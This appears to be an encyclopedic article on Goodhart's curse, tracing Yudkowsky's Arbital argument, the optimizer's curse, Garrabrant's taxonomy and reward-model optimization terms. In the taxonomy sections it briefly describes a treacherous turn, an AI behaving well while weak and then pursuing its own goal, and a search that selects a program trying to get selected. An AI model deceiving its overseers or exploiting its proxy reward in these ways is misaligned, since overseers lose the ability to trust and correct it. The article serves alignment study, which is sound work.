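# Goodhart's curse: the Arbital argument and its tests in reward-model research

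## Goodhart's law, the optimizer's curse and the Arbital page that joined them

Goodhart's curse is the claim that an agent optimizing a proxy for what people value will tend to select the options whose value the proxy most overestimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, coined the name on Arbital, a website intended as a successor to Wikipedia. He combined two older ideas: Goodhart's law, from monetary economics, and the optimizer's curse, from decision analysis, in which analysts rank options by their estimated value. He was concerned with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want.

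The true value, V, is what the people setting a task want. The proxy, U, is the measure that the agent optimizes in place of V. The error, X, is the proxy minus the true value, so U = V + X. For example, a school may care how much its pupils understand (V) and reward teachers for test scores (U). X then covers luck and everything else that raises scores without raising understanding. Goodhart's curse is the claim that the option with the highest U will probably have a positive X, even if X averages zero over all the options.

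Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, the page that set this out, existed by the autumn of 2017, though its exact first date is uncertain. *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a guide to the site's alignment writing, dates that work to between about 2015 and 2017, and Worley's *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2019) cites the page as a work of 2017. Sören Mind's comment on the page, *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, is dated 28 October 2017. People were linking to *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse*, a post in which the mathematician Scott Garrabrant credits the term to Yudkowsky, by the first days of that month. Arbital's makers gave up the project the same year. The text survives on the forum LessWrong, whose team described the move in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), and on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the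 same material.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in the United Kingdom, wrote that an "observed statistical regularity" tends "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank may notice that growth in some measure of money and later inflation move together, but if it sets a target for money growth to control inflation, the relationship tends to break down. Most people know the version that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published in 1997, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

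In Arbital's main example, a regulator requires every bank to hold capital reserves of 3%, under one particular definition of "capital reserves". Before the rule, the ratio gives an outsider some idea of how stable a bank is. Afterwards, accountants rearrange balance sheets to make the legal figure as high as they can, and the outsider learns much less from it. Worley retells a cruder case from colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that a tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

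In both cases somebody has a reason to raise the measure and finds an easier way to do it than raising the true value. Goodhart's law is a warning that this happens, but it doesn't explain how the bad cases come to rank highest or how to calculate the size of the error.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Selection can also favor overestimates when nobody is gaming the measure. The simplest case is the winner's curse in auctions. In Arbital's version, an item is worth exactly $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus normally distributed noise. Each bidder is as likely to bid $2 too high as $2 too low, so each one's bids are right on average. But the highest bid wins, and it probably contains an upward error, so winning is evidence of having overbid.

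The same thing happens to anyone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one that looks best, as Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed. They consider a decision maker with n options, whose true values are V(1) to V(n). By "true" they mean the values that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. An actual analysis produces estimates, U(1) to U(n). Suppose these are conditionally unbiased, which means that whatever the true values happen to be, each estimate is right on average:

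E[U(i) | V(1), …, V(n)] = V(i) for every option i.

Here E stands for the average over many repetitions. Call the option with the highest estimate c, for "chosen". The result is that

E[U(c) − V(c)] ≥ 0.

On average, then, the estimate of the chosen option is at least as high as its true value. A person who always chooses this way should expect to be disappointed, even though no individual estimate is biased upwards.

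The proof is short in the form that the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim gives in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019). Let b be the option that is truly best. Since b is best, V(b) is at least V(c), and since c has the highest estimate, U(c) is at least U(b). It follows that

U(c) − V(c) ≥ U(c) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

The last term averages zero because b is fixed by the true values and its estimate is unbiased. The same is true of the estimation error for any option named in advance, but it need not be true for c, which was chosen because its estimate was highest. The same steps split the expected disappointment into the average margin by which the highest estimate exceeds the best option's estimate and the average true value lost by choosing a worse option. Ties aside, both parts are zero only if the best option always has the highest estimate.

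Smith and Winkler's first example has three options, each worth exactly zero. The estimates of their values are independent, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment from choosing that option is 0.85 standard deviations. The decision maker loses nothing by choosing it, since the options are equally good, but expects too much from it.

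The average error grows with the number of options, but at a slowing rate. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a passage from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook that Luke Muehlhauser quoted in his 2011 LessWrong post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. In the auction, if ten people bid and the noise in their bids has a standard deviation of $2, the winning bid for the $10 item averages about $13.08.

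Equal options are the worst case for disappointment, because even perfect estimates could not separate them. Smith and Winkler also simulated the choice with the three true values evenly spaced. A reader, Tim Nieman, pointed out that their published numbers were wrong. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the corrected figures, some of which appear here. Gaps and disappointments are in standard deviations of the estimates.

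| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment, as first printed | Expected disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

With the correction, the curse is much more persistent than it first appeared. When the gap is two standard deviations, the decision maker finds the best option more than nine times in ten but still overestimates its value by a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

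Average disappointment is smaller when the errors are positively correlated. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks it. If the errors always go the same way, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and the average disappointment is zero, because an error shared by both options doesn't affect which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler expected errors to be partly shared in practice. For instance, several plans for developing one oil field will all rest on the same guess about how much oil is there.

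J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote about "postdecision surprises" in 1984, and Smith and Winkler adopted their idea of measuring the gap between what a decision maker expected and what she got. Smith and Winkler seem to have coined the phrase "optimizer's curse", as the statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). He adds that he published an article with a similar Bayesian analysis, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", a year after theirs, and that three works have cited it in twenty years.

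### Joining the two

The optimizer's curse supplies the mechanism that Goodhart's law lacks. Choosing the option with the highest noisy estimate tends to select one that is overestimated, even if nobody cheats. But Smith and Winkler's decision maker knows what she wants, and her estimates are inaccurate only because analysis is expensive. In their illustration, the estimates might come from a $50,000 consulting job, while working out the true values would cost millions. Spending more on analysis would reduce the error.

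More computing power does not remove the error when the goal itself is wrong. Suppose people try to convey their values V to an AI system, which ends up with a utility function U that assigns every outcome a number for how strongly the system prefers it. Even if the system calculates U perfectly, X will be as large as before, because the error is now in the definition of U.

Yudkowsky treated errors of definition the way Smith and Winkler treated errors of estimation. According to the Arbital page, a search for very high U "seeks out upward divergence of U from V". He calls such optimization neutral, meaning that the agent is not trying to lower V or find loopholes. It looks for high U, which is unusually common where the definition went wrong. In this version of Goodhart's law, selection is enough to cause the divergence, even if nobody deliberately games the measure.

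The step is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the 2006 theorem, which assumes unbiased estimates. Mistakes in defining a goal have no particular reason to average out to zero. They are also fixed features of the definition, whereas the theorem averages over fresh random errors. Yudkowsky conceded on the Arbital page that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

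Later writers have sometimes stated the claim more strongly than he did. Worley, for example, writes that optimizing a measure will implicitly maximize its divergence from the target. But the search maximizes U, the sum of V and X, so it can gain from both. In the bottom row of Smith and Winkler's table, it finds the best option 98% of the time. Worley uses the stronger claim to argue against methods that select on a proxy. Designers who adjust an AI system's algorithm will keep whichever changes make it look most aligned, and a system that infers human values from behaviour will keep whichever model fits best. He argues that such methods will reliably produce systems that depart from human values. Smith and Winkler's numbers don't support "reliably". The harm from selection depends on how large the errors are relative to the real differences between the options, which has to be measured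 for a goal that people have tried to put into a machine.

### Terms used in the experiments

The measuring has mostly taken place on language models, where researchers can write U down as a number for every answer. The number comes from a reward model, a neural network that scores a language model's answers. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. They then adjust the network until the preferred answers tend to score higher. The usual method sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

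1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B))),

so that only differences in score count. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The true value V is the quality that the developers are after, and the recorded preferences are a limited and noisy sample of it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the reward model to train a language model, called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Over many rounds, the policy drifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

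Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights. The policy draws n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This is close to Smith and Winkler's decision problem, in which a decision-maker estimates the value of each of n options and picks the one with the highest estimate. But here a single network produces all the estimates, so its errors may be biased, or shared between similar answers, in ways that the three-option example rules out.

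To compare how hard the two methods have optimized, researchers generally use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy's outputs have moved from the starting policy's. They take the ratio of each answer's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the starting policy, then average the logarithm of that ratio over the answers the optimized policy gives. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the starting policy gives a particular answer once in a thousand tries and the optimized policy always gives it, the KL divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

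For best-of-n sampling there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from how the winner is chosen. If a share F of the starting policy's answers score below a given answer, that answer wins when it is among the n draws and the other n − 1 all score lower. This makes it n × F^(n−1) times as likely as it was under the starting policy. (Ben-Haim uses the same factor to find the distribution of the highest of n estimates.) The log of that ratio is log n + (n − 1) log F. Among winning answers, log F averages −1/n, and substituting this gives the formula. The formula is exact when ties never occur and an upper bound when they do.

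Best-of-4 sampling thus moves a policy by 0.64 nats, best-of-10 by 1.40 and best-of-1,000 by 5.91. At large n, each tenfold increase in the number of answers adds only about 2.3 nats. The formula doesn't depend on the prompt or the quality of the reward model, so a researcher can apply the same amount of optimization to a good proxy and a bad one and compare the effects on V.

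## The argument: a neutral search finds the proxy's overestimates

Yudkowsky's argument treats an AI system as a chooser with a very large number of possible actions or plans in front of it. The Arbital page gives the argument in running prose, but it breaks down into steps:

1. People have true values, V.
2. They try to convey V to an AI system through some method of value learning. The system ends up with a utility function U, which differs from V by an error X.
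3. Suppose that U is "locally" unbiased, so that for any option named in advance the error averages zero.
4. The system searches a large number of options and picks one with a very high U.
5. Since U = V + X, an option can reach a very high U by being good, by being overrated, or both. Options with a very high U therefore tend to have a higher X than options in general.
6. The system thus tends to pick options for which U − V is positive, especially in regions where the value learning worked badly and the errors vary most.

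None of these steps requires the system to be hostile. Yudkowsky compares the system to a genie granting a wish. An evil genie would know what the wisher meant and look for an outcome that satisfied the wording while making V as low as possible. A neutral genie can also do great harm, but it has no reason to lower V, so V may still turn out high. The outcome depends on how large the proxy's errors are and which options have them.

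### Ten actions

Yudkowsky gives an example in which an agent has unbiased estimates of the value of ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100.

The highest of five normally distributed numbers lies, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above their mean. The highest estimate among the good actions therefore averages about $12.30, and the highest among the bad actions averages about $96. Each bad action has a 63% chance of an estimate below $12.30, but all five estimates are below it only about 10% of the time (0.63⁵), so the agent picks a bad action about 90% of the time. The action it picks has an average estimate of about $99 and an average true value of about −$17. Picking at random would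 give an average true value of −$5, so in this case choosing the highest estimate is worse than ignoring the estimates.

This matters because many people consider the optimizer's curse harmless. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman stresses that the optimizer expects too much from its decisions but isn't making bad ones. Commenters on Worley's 2019 LessWrong post, *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, raised the same objection. One imagined an AI that can tell which of two options is better but has no idea how good either is. It can never be disappointed, yet it makes the same choices as an AI that predicts a value for everything. Another argued that people who optimize will be disappointed but will still do better on average than people who don't, under assumptions about the errors that the commenter considered "fairly weak".

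The objection is right when all the estimates are about equally noisy. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects. Their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. The estimate for the top-ranked project was typically about 50 lives too high, but that project was the best more than half the time, and a donor would have been right to choose it.

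The result changed when titotal made the errors four times as wide for half of the projects without changing the spread of true effects. One of the noisy projects then had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Donors who always chose the highest estimate saved only a little over half as many lives as donors who chose the highest estimate among the less noisy projects. An AI that could only compare options would do just as badly if it used the same estimates. The assumption that the commenter called weak fails in Yudkowsky's example, where the least reliable estimates belong to the worst actions.

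### The Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler proposed a correction, which Muehlhauser recommended in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. The decision maker treats each estimate as evidence and combines it with a prior, meaning what she believed about the option's value before the analysis. If everything is normally distributed, the formula is

adjusted estimate = αU + (1 − α)m, with α = 1 / (1 + (e/s)²).

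Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior over true values, and e is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. As e grows relative to s, α falls from near one, where the estimate hardly moves, to near zero, where the decision maker relies mostly on the prior.

Suppose the agent with ten actions has a prior with a mean of $0 and a standard deviation of $20. For an action with an error of $100, α is about 0.04, so an estimate of $100 shrinks to about $4. For an action with an error of $2, α is 0.99, so an estimate of $12 shrinks only to about $11.90, and the agent now picks the good action. Over many repetitions, an agent that shrinks its estimates this way would pick a bad action well under 1% of the time.

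The correction works because, among all the options that the agent rates at $4 after the adjustment, the mean true value is $4, and the same holds for any other rating. The raw estimates are right on average for a given true value, which is less useful because the agent knows only the estimates when it chooses. The adjusted estimates stay right on average even when the agent picks the highest one. In titotal's simulations, the adjusted estimate for the top project was as likely to be too low as too high. The donor also made the right choice between the noisy and the better-measured projects 75% of the time, up from 30%.

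Yudkowsky objects that this correction assumes a correct prior and correct figures for the errors. If the agent wrongly believes that the $100 error is only $10, then α is 0.8, the estimate of $100 shrinks only to $80, and the bad action beats the good one, which is at $11.90. An agent that makes this mistake about all five bad actions picks one of them 89% of the time, so the correction barely helps. If it makes the mistake about only one of the five, it picks that action 36% of the time. Even if the agent thinks the error is $54, about half its real size, an estimate of $100 still beats the good action.

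Such mistakes do more harm when the search is wide. Even if the agent judges its errors correctly for nearly every option, its correction lowers only the overestimates it knows about. The top of the adjusted ranking will therefore include unusually many options whose errors it has underestimated. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), a statistics paper, makes the related point that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the choice of prior when there has been selection. It proposes giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor to reduce that sensitivity.

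The figures are hard to get right in practice. As titotal points out, nobody observes true effects directly, so an analyst who sees widely scattered estimates can't easily tell how much of the scatter is error. Where good data exist, the uncertainty tends to be small already. Partly for such reasons, GiveWell, an organization that ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse, but it does discount some doubtful findings. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence that they raise incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment.

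Abram Demski raised a more basic objection to the remedy in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), where he withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning removes this kind of disappointment. A Bayesian agent expects no disappointment only because it treats its own prior as objectively correct. Its estimates may stay systematically too high even as it updates on what it observes. Demski thinks calibration helps more, because a calibrated learner corrects its estimates when estimates of that size have tended to be wrong in one direction. But it learns this from experience, so extreme values it has rarely met remain a problem. The *AISC team report*, from the research programme AI Safety Camp, adds that optimal actions usually lie far from the cases where designers have plenty of data about the true value, so the agent has to rely heavily on prior information about how reliable the proxy is.

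More evidence doesn't help if the designers defined the goal wrongly. The Arbital page introduces a third quantity, T, the formal target that the designers tell the system to learn about. They hope that T matches V. As the system learns more, its estimate U should approach T, and the errors that come from ignorance of T should shrink. But learning won't correct the places where T itself is higher than V, and the search will still favour them. Yudkowsky gives much the same reply to the idea that a system could protect people by being cautious wherever it is uncertain about their values.

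### Four conditions for a safe search

Yudkowsky names four conditions for reasoning effectively about a large space of options. Any one of them would do:

- The agent has a good prior over how good the options are, and it knows how large the errors in its estimates are.
- The estimates are very precise.
- The options mostly share the same errors, with little error peculiar to each one.
- The best options have a true advantage larger than the uncertainty in the estimates.

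The Bayesian remedy relies on the prior and the known error sizes. The ten actions also illustrate the other three conditions. If better analysis cut the error on the bad actions from $100 to $10, the agent would pick one of them less than 1% of the time, even without a prior. The same would be true if the good actions were worth $280 instead of $10, which would raise their lead from $30 to $300.

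An error shared by all ten estimates would not affect which action the agent picks. If only the five bad actions share an error, their estimates rise and fall together, so the agent in effect faces one bad action instead of five. It then picks a bad action 37% of the time, which is much better than 90% but still not safe.

### Searching without a list

Most AI systems choose an option without estimating the value of every alternative. They often use gradient ascent, in which the system calculates which small change to its current position would raise U fastest, makes that change, and repeats. It evaluates only a tiny part of the space.

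The Arbital page nevertheless counts this as implicit selection, because U decides where the search ends up. The slope of U is the slope of V plus the slope of X:

∇U = ∇V + ∇X.

The system rates a step that raises V by one and X by three as highly as one that raises V by four. Early on, there may be many ways to raise V. When those run out, the system can still raise the proxy wherever X can increase, and it will keep doing so even if V starts to fall, as long as X rises faster than V falls.

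The theorem about choosing from a list of n estimates doesn't directly apply to gradient ascent, which can stop at a nearby peak far from the largest errors. The number of possible options may therefore greatly overstate how much the system has searched. But following the gradient can also lead the system to errors that random sampling would hardly ever find. In a comment on the Arbital page, Sören Mind connected the curse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network give the wrong answer. People usually find them by following a gradient. Mind suggested that picking the best of n data points is a similar search, but one that works more like evolution.

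### The prediction about more powerful systems

Yudkowsky predicts that the curse will get worse as an AI becomes more powerful, because a more powerful system searches a larger space and can exploit smaller loopholes that a weaker system would never have reached. The ten-action example shows this effect when the agent is given more or fewer actions of each kind, with the same values and errors. Only the row with five of each is Yudkowsky's.

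| Actions of each kind | Chance of picking a bad one | Average estimate of the action picked | Average true value of the action picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | $37 | −$1.50 |
| 2 | 61% | $58 | −$8.40 |
| 5 | 90% | $99 | −$17.10 |
| 10 | 99% | $134 | −$19.70 |

Picking at random gives −$5 in every row. By following its estimates, the agent does better than that with one action of each kind and worse with two or more of each. Someone who saw only the estimates would think the agent was improving with each row.

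This is why Yudkowsky connects the curse with what he calls a context disaster. *Context disaster* defines this as a case where an AI's good behaviour while it is not yet very intelligent fails to predict good outcomes once it is more intelligent or has more freedom to act. A system may behave well during development only because it hasn't yet found the places where U is badly wrong. According to the page, people who expect alignment to be difficult would rate their surprise at such a failure at about one out of ten.

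But a more powerful system may also make better estimates. If its errors come from ignorance, greater ability could reduce them faster than the wider search exposes them, and the true value of its choices would rise. The prediction is therefore strongest for errors in the target T, which the system has no reason to correct. Later experiments with language models have tested whether greater capability makes the divergence worse.

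### What the statistics leave open

The argument is statistically sound up to step 5 if the errors are unbiased, because the expected error of the chosen option is then zero or more, by the 2006 theorem. The ten-action example also supports step 6, since the options with the widest errors produce most of the extreme estimates. It doesn't follow that the error will be large, that the true value will be low, or that more searching will lower the true value.

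The curse does serious damage only if large errors exist, the search can reach them, and the options that have them are bad. Yudkowsky's example, with its $100 errors, meets all three conditions by design. If the uncertain actions were also worth $10, the agent would pick one of them 97% of the time, expecting well over $100 and getting $10, but it would lose nothing by the choice.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that in most real applications the objective that developers write down is only a proxy for what they intend, because high-level human goals are hard to express precisely in mathematics. This is a reason to expect errors in the proxy, but it doesn't show how large they are. The best source for why a search would reach large errors is Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation*, another Arbital page, last edited in 2016. He hypothesizes that for most utility functions people might try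 to formalize or teach, the maximum will lie at what looks to us like a "weird extreme" of the possible solutions. If so, a powerful search will usually leave the familiar cases in which people checked that U and V agreed.

According to a version of Goodhart's law in the LessWrong discussion of *The Reverse Goodhart Problem*, a correlation between U and V in familiar cases is not in itself a good reason to expect one far outside those cases. Maximizing U is still fine, according to the same discussion, if U is close enough to V. If U carried no information about V among the extreme options, the system's choice would be about as good as a typical extreme option, which is a disaster only if most such options are bad. Yudkowsky believes they are, but that belief is about what people value and cannot be derived from the statistics of selection.

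The true value can also fall when every option has the same distribution of errors. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated an industry of 50 firms. Each firm's performance was its skill, either 0 or 1 with equal odds, plus luck. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. The share of highly skilled firms kept rising when luck followed a normal distribution, but when extreme luck was far more common, the share rose at first and then fell almost to its initial 50%. By then, firms could survive only with extreme performance, which was more likely to reflect luck than skill.

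This happened when each firm drew its luck once, on entering the industry, and kept it. When Denrell and colleagues gave every firm new luck in each period, the share of skilled firms kept rising even with the extreme distribution, because a firm that had been lucky once would probably not be as lucky again. A mistake in the definition of U is like luck that a firm keeps, because an overrated plan gets the same high score every time the system checks it against U.

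## Garrabrant's counterexample and the division into mechanisms

Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had convincingly written out the conditions for the curse. He then gave a case, which the Arbital page credits to Scott Garrabrant, where optimizing the proxy works well. In this case, U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, and the agent can observe only U. Its best strategy is to pick the option with the highest U, which will probably have a very high V too.

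Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. U, their sum, then has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of a million draws from a normal distribution averages 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest U among a million options is about 6.9. Because V and X vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any given U:

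E[V | U] = U/2.

The chosen option therefore has an expected V of about 3.4. An agent that could observe V directly would get about 4.9.

The agent overestimates its choice by a large 3.4 but still does very well. The chosen option has a below-average V only about one time in a million. Expected V also rises with more search, from 1.1 with ten options to 2.3 with a thousand. Even if the errors were ten times as wide as the true differences, the top option in a million would have a U of about 49 and an expected V of about 0.5, which is still better than a random choice.

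Because the errors all have the same spread, Smith and Winkler's correction halves every estimate and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent had already made the right choice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only "a very weak Goodhart's law" when the errors are normally distributed.

Part of this result holds for errors of any shape, as long as they are independent of V. An option with a high V needs less luck to reach a given U than an option with a low V does, so reaching it can't be evidence of a below-average V. For any threshold t,

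E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V].

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post, takes up the question Arbital left open. In the comments, one of its writers points out that independent errors can cancel the benefit of selection if their tails are heavy enough, but can't make selection worse than a random choice. Selection can do worse than that only if the errors depend on the true values, as they do among Yudkowsky's ten actions, where the worst actions have the widest errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and defines a strong form of the law, in which optimizing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum.

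A commenter on the same post showed that the normal example can fail when the error depends on V. If V has a standard deviation of one and every option has an independent error with a standard deviation of two, the top option in a million has an expected V of about 2.2, and a wider search would raise it further. If the error is then removed from every option whose V is more than one point from the average, the proxy becomes more accurate, but the top option almost always comes from the mediocre group that still has error. Its U is near 10, but its expected V is about 0.55, and V in that group never exceeds one however wide the search becomes.

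### The smile maximizer

Yudkowsky himself hints at a condition with an imagined AI that people train to produce smiles (U) as a proxy for happiness (V). Maximizing smiles would destroy happiness, because the largest possible number of smiles would consist of tiny molecular smiley faces, which contain no happiness. But an AI that pursued true happiness among human beings would also produce more smiles than there would otherwise have been, even if that was only about 10⁻³⁰ of the possible number.

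The normal example has no such asymmetry. Picking the option with the highest U out of a million gives a V about 3.4 standard deviations above its mean, and the same holds with U and V swapped. Yudkowsky loosely suggests that in the smile case U has many local peaks, one of which is at the peak of V, but that U's highest peak is somewhere else, where V is low. On this account, people see smiles and happiness go together because everything they have observed lies near the shared peak.

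This describes a harmful case well, but it doesn't help anyone recognize one beforehand, since nobody can list the peaks of U. In a comment on the Arbital page, Sören Mind suggested looking at the space the AI can search. People usually define V by high-level features, such as happiness, and an AI that estimates those features with a neural network can adjust thousands of details of the world until the estimate is high. In Mind's view, Garrabrant's example doesn't go wrong because a point in a two-dimensional normal distribution has no such details to adjust.

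### Three levels of the curse

Garrabrant proposed three mechanisms in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*. He called the mildest regressing to the mean and illustrated it with the independent, normally distributed V and X used above. The agent gets less than U suggests, but often has no better way to choose.

At the next level, optimization removes the correlation, because U and V can be closely correlated across all the options but not among those where U is highest. In Garrabrant's simplest example, U is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, with every number equally likely, and V is the remainder when U is divided by 1,000. V equals U everywhere except at 1,000, where V is zero. The correlation is 0.994, but the option with the highest U has the lowest possible V. The example has the same asymmetry as the smile maximizer, since an agent that maximized V would choose 999, where U is also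 nearly at its maximum.

A moderate search does well in this example. If the agent draws ten numbers at random and keeps the one with the highest U, V averages about 900, and with thirty draws it averages about 939. With a thousand draws, the agent will probably draw the one bad option, and the average falls to about 370. With ten thousand, it is close to zero. The results of a ten-draw search would show no sign of this problem, except in the rare case where the agent drew 1,000.

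Garrabrant thought another version was more realistic. U and V again follow a correlated normal distribution, but only points inside a large circle are possible. The correlation describes the options that occur naturally, and the circle represents the limits of what can exist. V is zero where U is highest on the circle. Suppose the circle has a radius of 5, both quantities have a standard deviation of one, and their correlation is 0.8. V can be as high as 3.1 when U is 3.9, but at most 2.2 when U is 4.5 and 1.0 when U is 4.9. Random sampling would rarely get that far, because only about one point in a hundred million has a U above 4.5, but an optimizer that can construct options might go there directly.

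At the highest level, an adversary wants something, W, that competes with V for the same resources. For example, an employer who wants working software (V) might reward programmers for the number of lines they write (U). A programmer who would rather do nothing (W) can write a script that generates thousands of useless lines. The adversary needs to corrupt the measure only at the highest values of U, because those are the only ones the employer rewards. Garrabrant thought this mechanism contributed most to Goodhart's original law. He also used it to describe a treacherous turn, in which an AI does what people want while it is weak and pursues its own goal once it has enough power.

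Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that a large and rich enough search space is bound to include some options that carry out adversarial strategies. Adversaries can therefore appear even in neutral optimization, where nobody set out to game the measure. For example, a neutral search for programs with high scores might select a program that is trying to get selected.

### From three levels to four types

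Garrabrant later marked the post as deprecated and recommended a new version, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, published on 30 December 2017 according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. The new version renames the three mechanisms and adds a fourth, causal one. Most of its examples are about height and basketball skill.

| Type | Why a higher U fails to bring a higher V | Example | Suggested response |
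|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for U also selects for error | Height helps, but a random seven-footer probably plays worse than the best player, who is 6′3″ | Pick the highest U anyway, but expect less than it suggests |
| Causal | Somebody raises U by a route that doesn't affect V | A person who wants to be taller practises basketball | Check that U causes V, or choose among existing options instead of altering them |
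| Extremal | Very high values of U occur only in unusual conditions | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk | Choose a high U, but not an extreme one |
| Adversarial | Agents with other goals arrange to score highly on U | Aspiring professionals lie about their height | Keep the measure secret; little else is known to work |

The advice for the regressional type is too simple, as Demski and Garrabrant themselves show with an example in which the highest U is the wrong choice even though the error is independent. V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is either +10 or −10 with even odds. If one option has a U of 11 and another has a U of −8, their true values are almost certainly 1 and 2, so the second is better. Given ten options, an agent that picks the highest U gets an average V of 1.12, while one that first works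 out which error each option probably has gets 1.54. The advice is right when a higher U always means a higher expected V, as it does when the errors are normally distributed with equal variance.

David Manheim then helped Garrabrant turn the taxonomy into a paper, according to *New paper* (2018), an announcement by Garrabrant's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model a regulator who cannot observe V and allows only system states in which U is at least some threshold. They define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization makes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy collapse.

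That definition includes harmless cases. In the normal example, the correlation between U and V is 0.71 over all the options but only about 0.30 among the top 1%, because the selected options differ little in U while their errors still vary. An extra point of U still brings half a point of V on average, so a regulator who finds the correlation falling can't conclude that further selection would make things worse. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional type the most fundamental one, since no inexact measure can avoid it.

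They also divide the extremal type by cause. Sometimes the proxy's designers used too simple a model, such as a straight line or a gentle curve fitted to data in which the more complicated terms were small. Selection then moves to a region where those terms are large. In other cases the relationship changes beyond some boundary. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for, so the relationship between measured speed and damage changes there. More data from ordinary conditions can improve a crude model, but it can't reveal a change that happens only outside those conditions.

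Their examples of the causal type involve a teacher, who may weaken the correlation between two tests by training pupils in general test-taking skills, because the pupils then differ less in something both tests measured. If the teacher instead alters the grades, the measure rises without any effect on learning. Within the adversarial type, they distinguish agents who exploit a measure for their own reasons from agents who do so because the regulator has offered them an incentive. They call the second case the cobra effect, after a story from colonial India about a bounty on cobras, similar to the one on rat tails in Hanoi.

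The term "Goodhart's curse" largely disappeared during this work. *Goodhart Taxonomy* lists the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse as examples of the regressional type, and the 2018 paper refers only to Goodhart effects. Demski and Garrabrant use "Goodhart's law" for the whole tendency of optimization to amplify small mistakes in a goal. Worley and others continued to write about the curse.

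The change of terms also separated Yudkowsky's mechanism from most of the disasters he had in mind. The mechanism, in which a search for high U also selects high X, is regressional, which Garrabrant considers by far the most benign type. Most of the disasters, including the smile maximizer, are extremal. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional type doesn't feel like anything the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it seems very broad.

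Demski and Garrabrant expect the regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial types to appear in roughly that order as optimization gets stronger. If so, a developer who has dealt with the mild types may still meet the severe ones later, with little warning. Researchers later used these types to interpret the curves they measured with reward models.

### When the errors are symmetric

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong reached a conclusion similar to that of the normal example without assuming a particular distribution. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he imagines an agent that knows U and knows that U is only a proxy. The agent has no idea in which direction the proxy is wrong, so it considers any pattern of errors X as likely as its opposite, −X. Since V = U − X and X averages to zero, the expected V of any plan equals its U. An agent trying to maximize V will therefore maximize U, and telling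 it only that its goal is a proxy would not change its behaviour.

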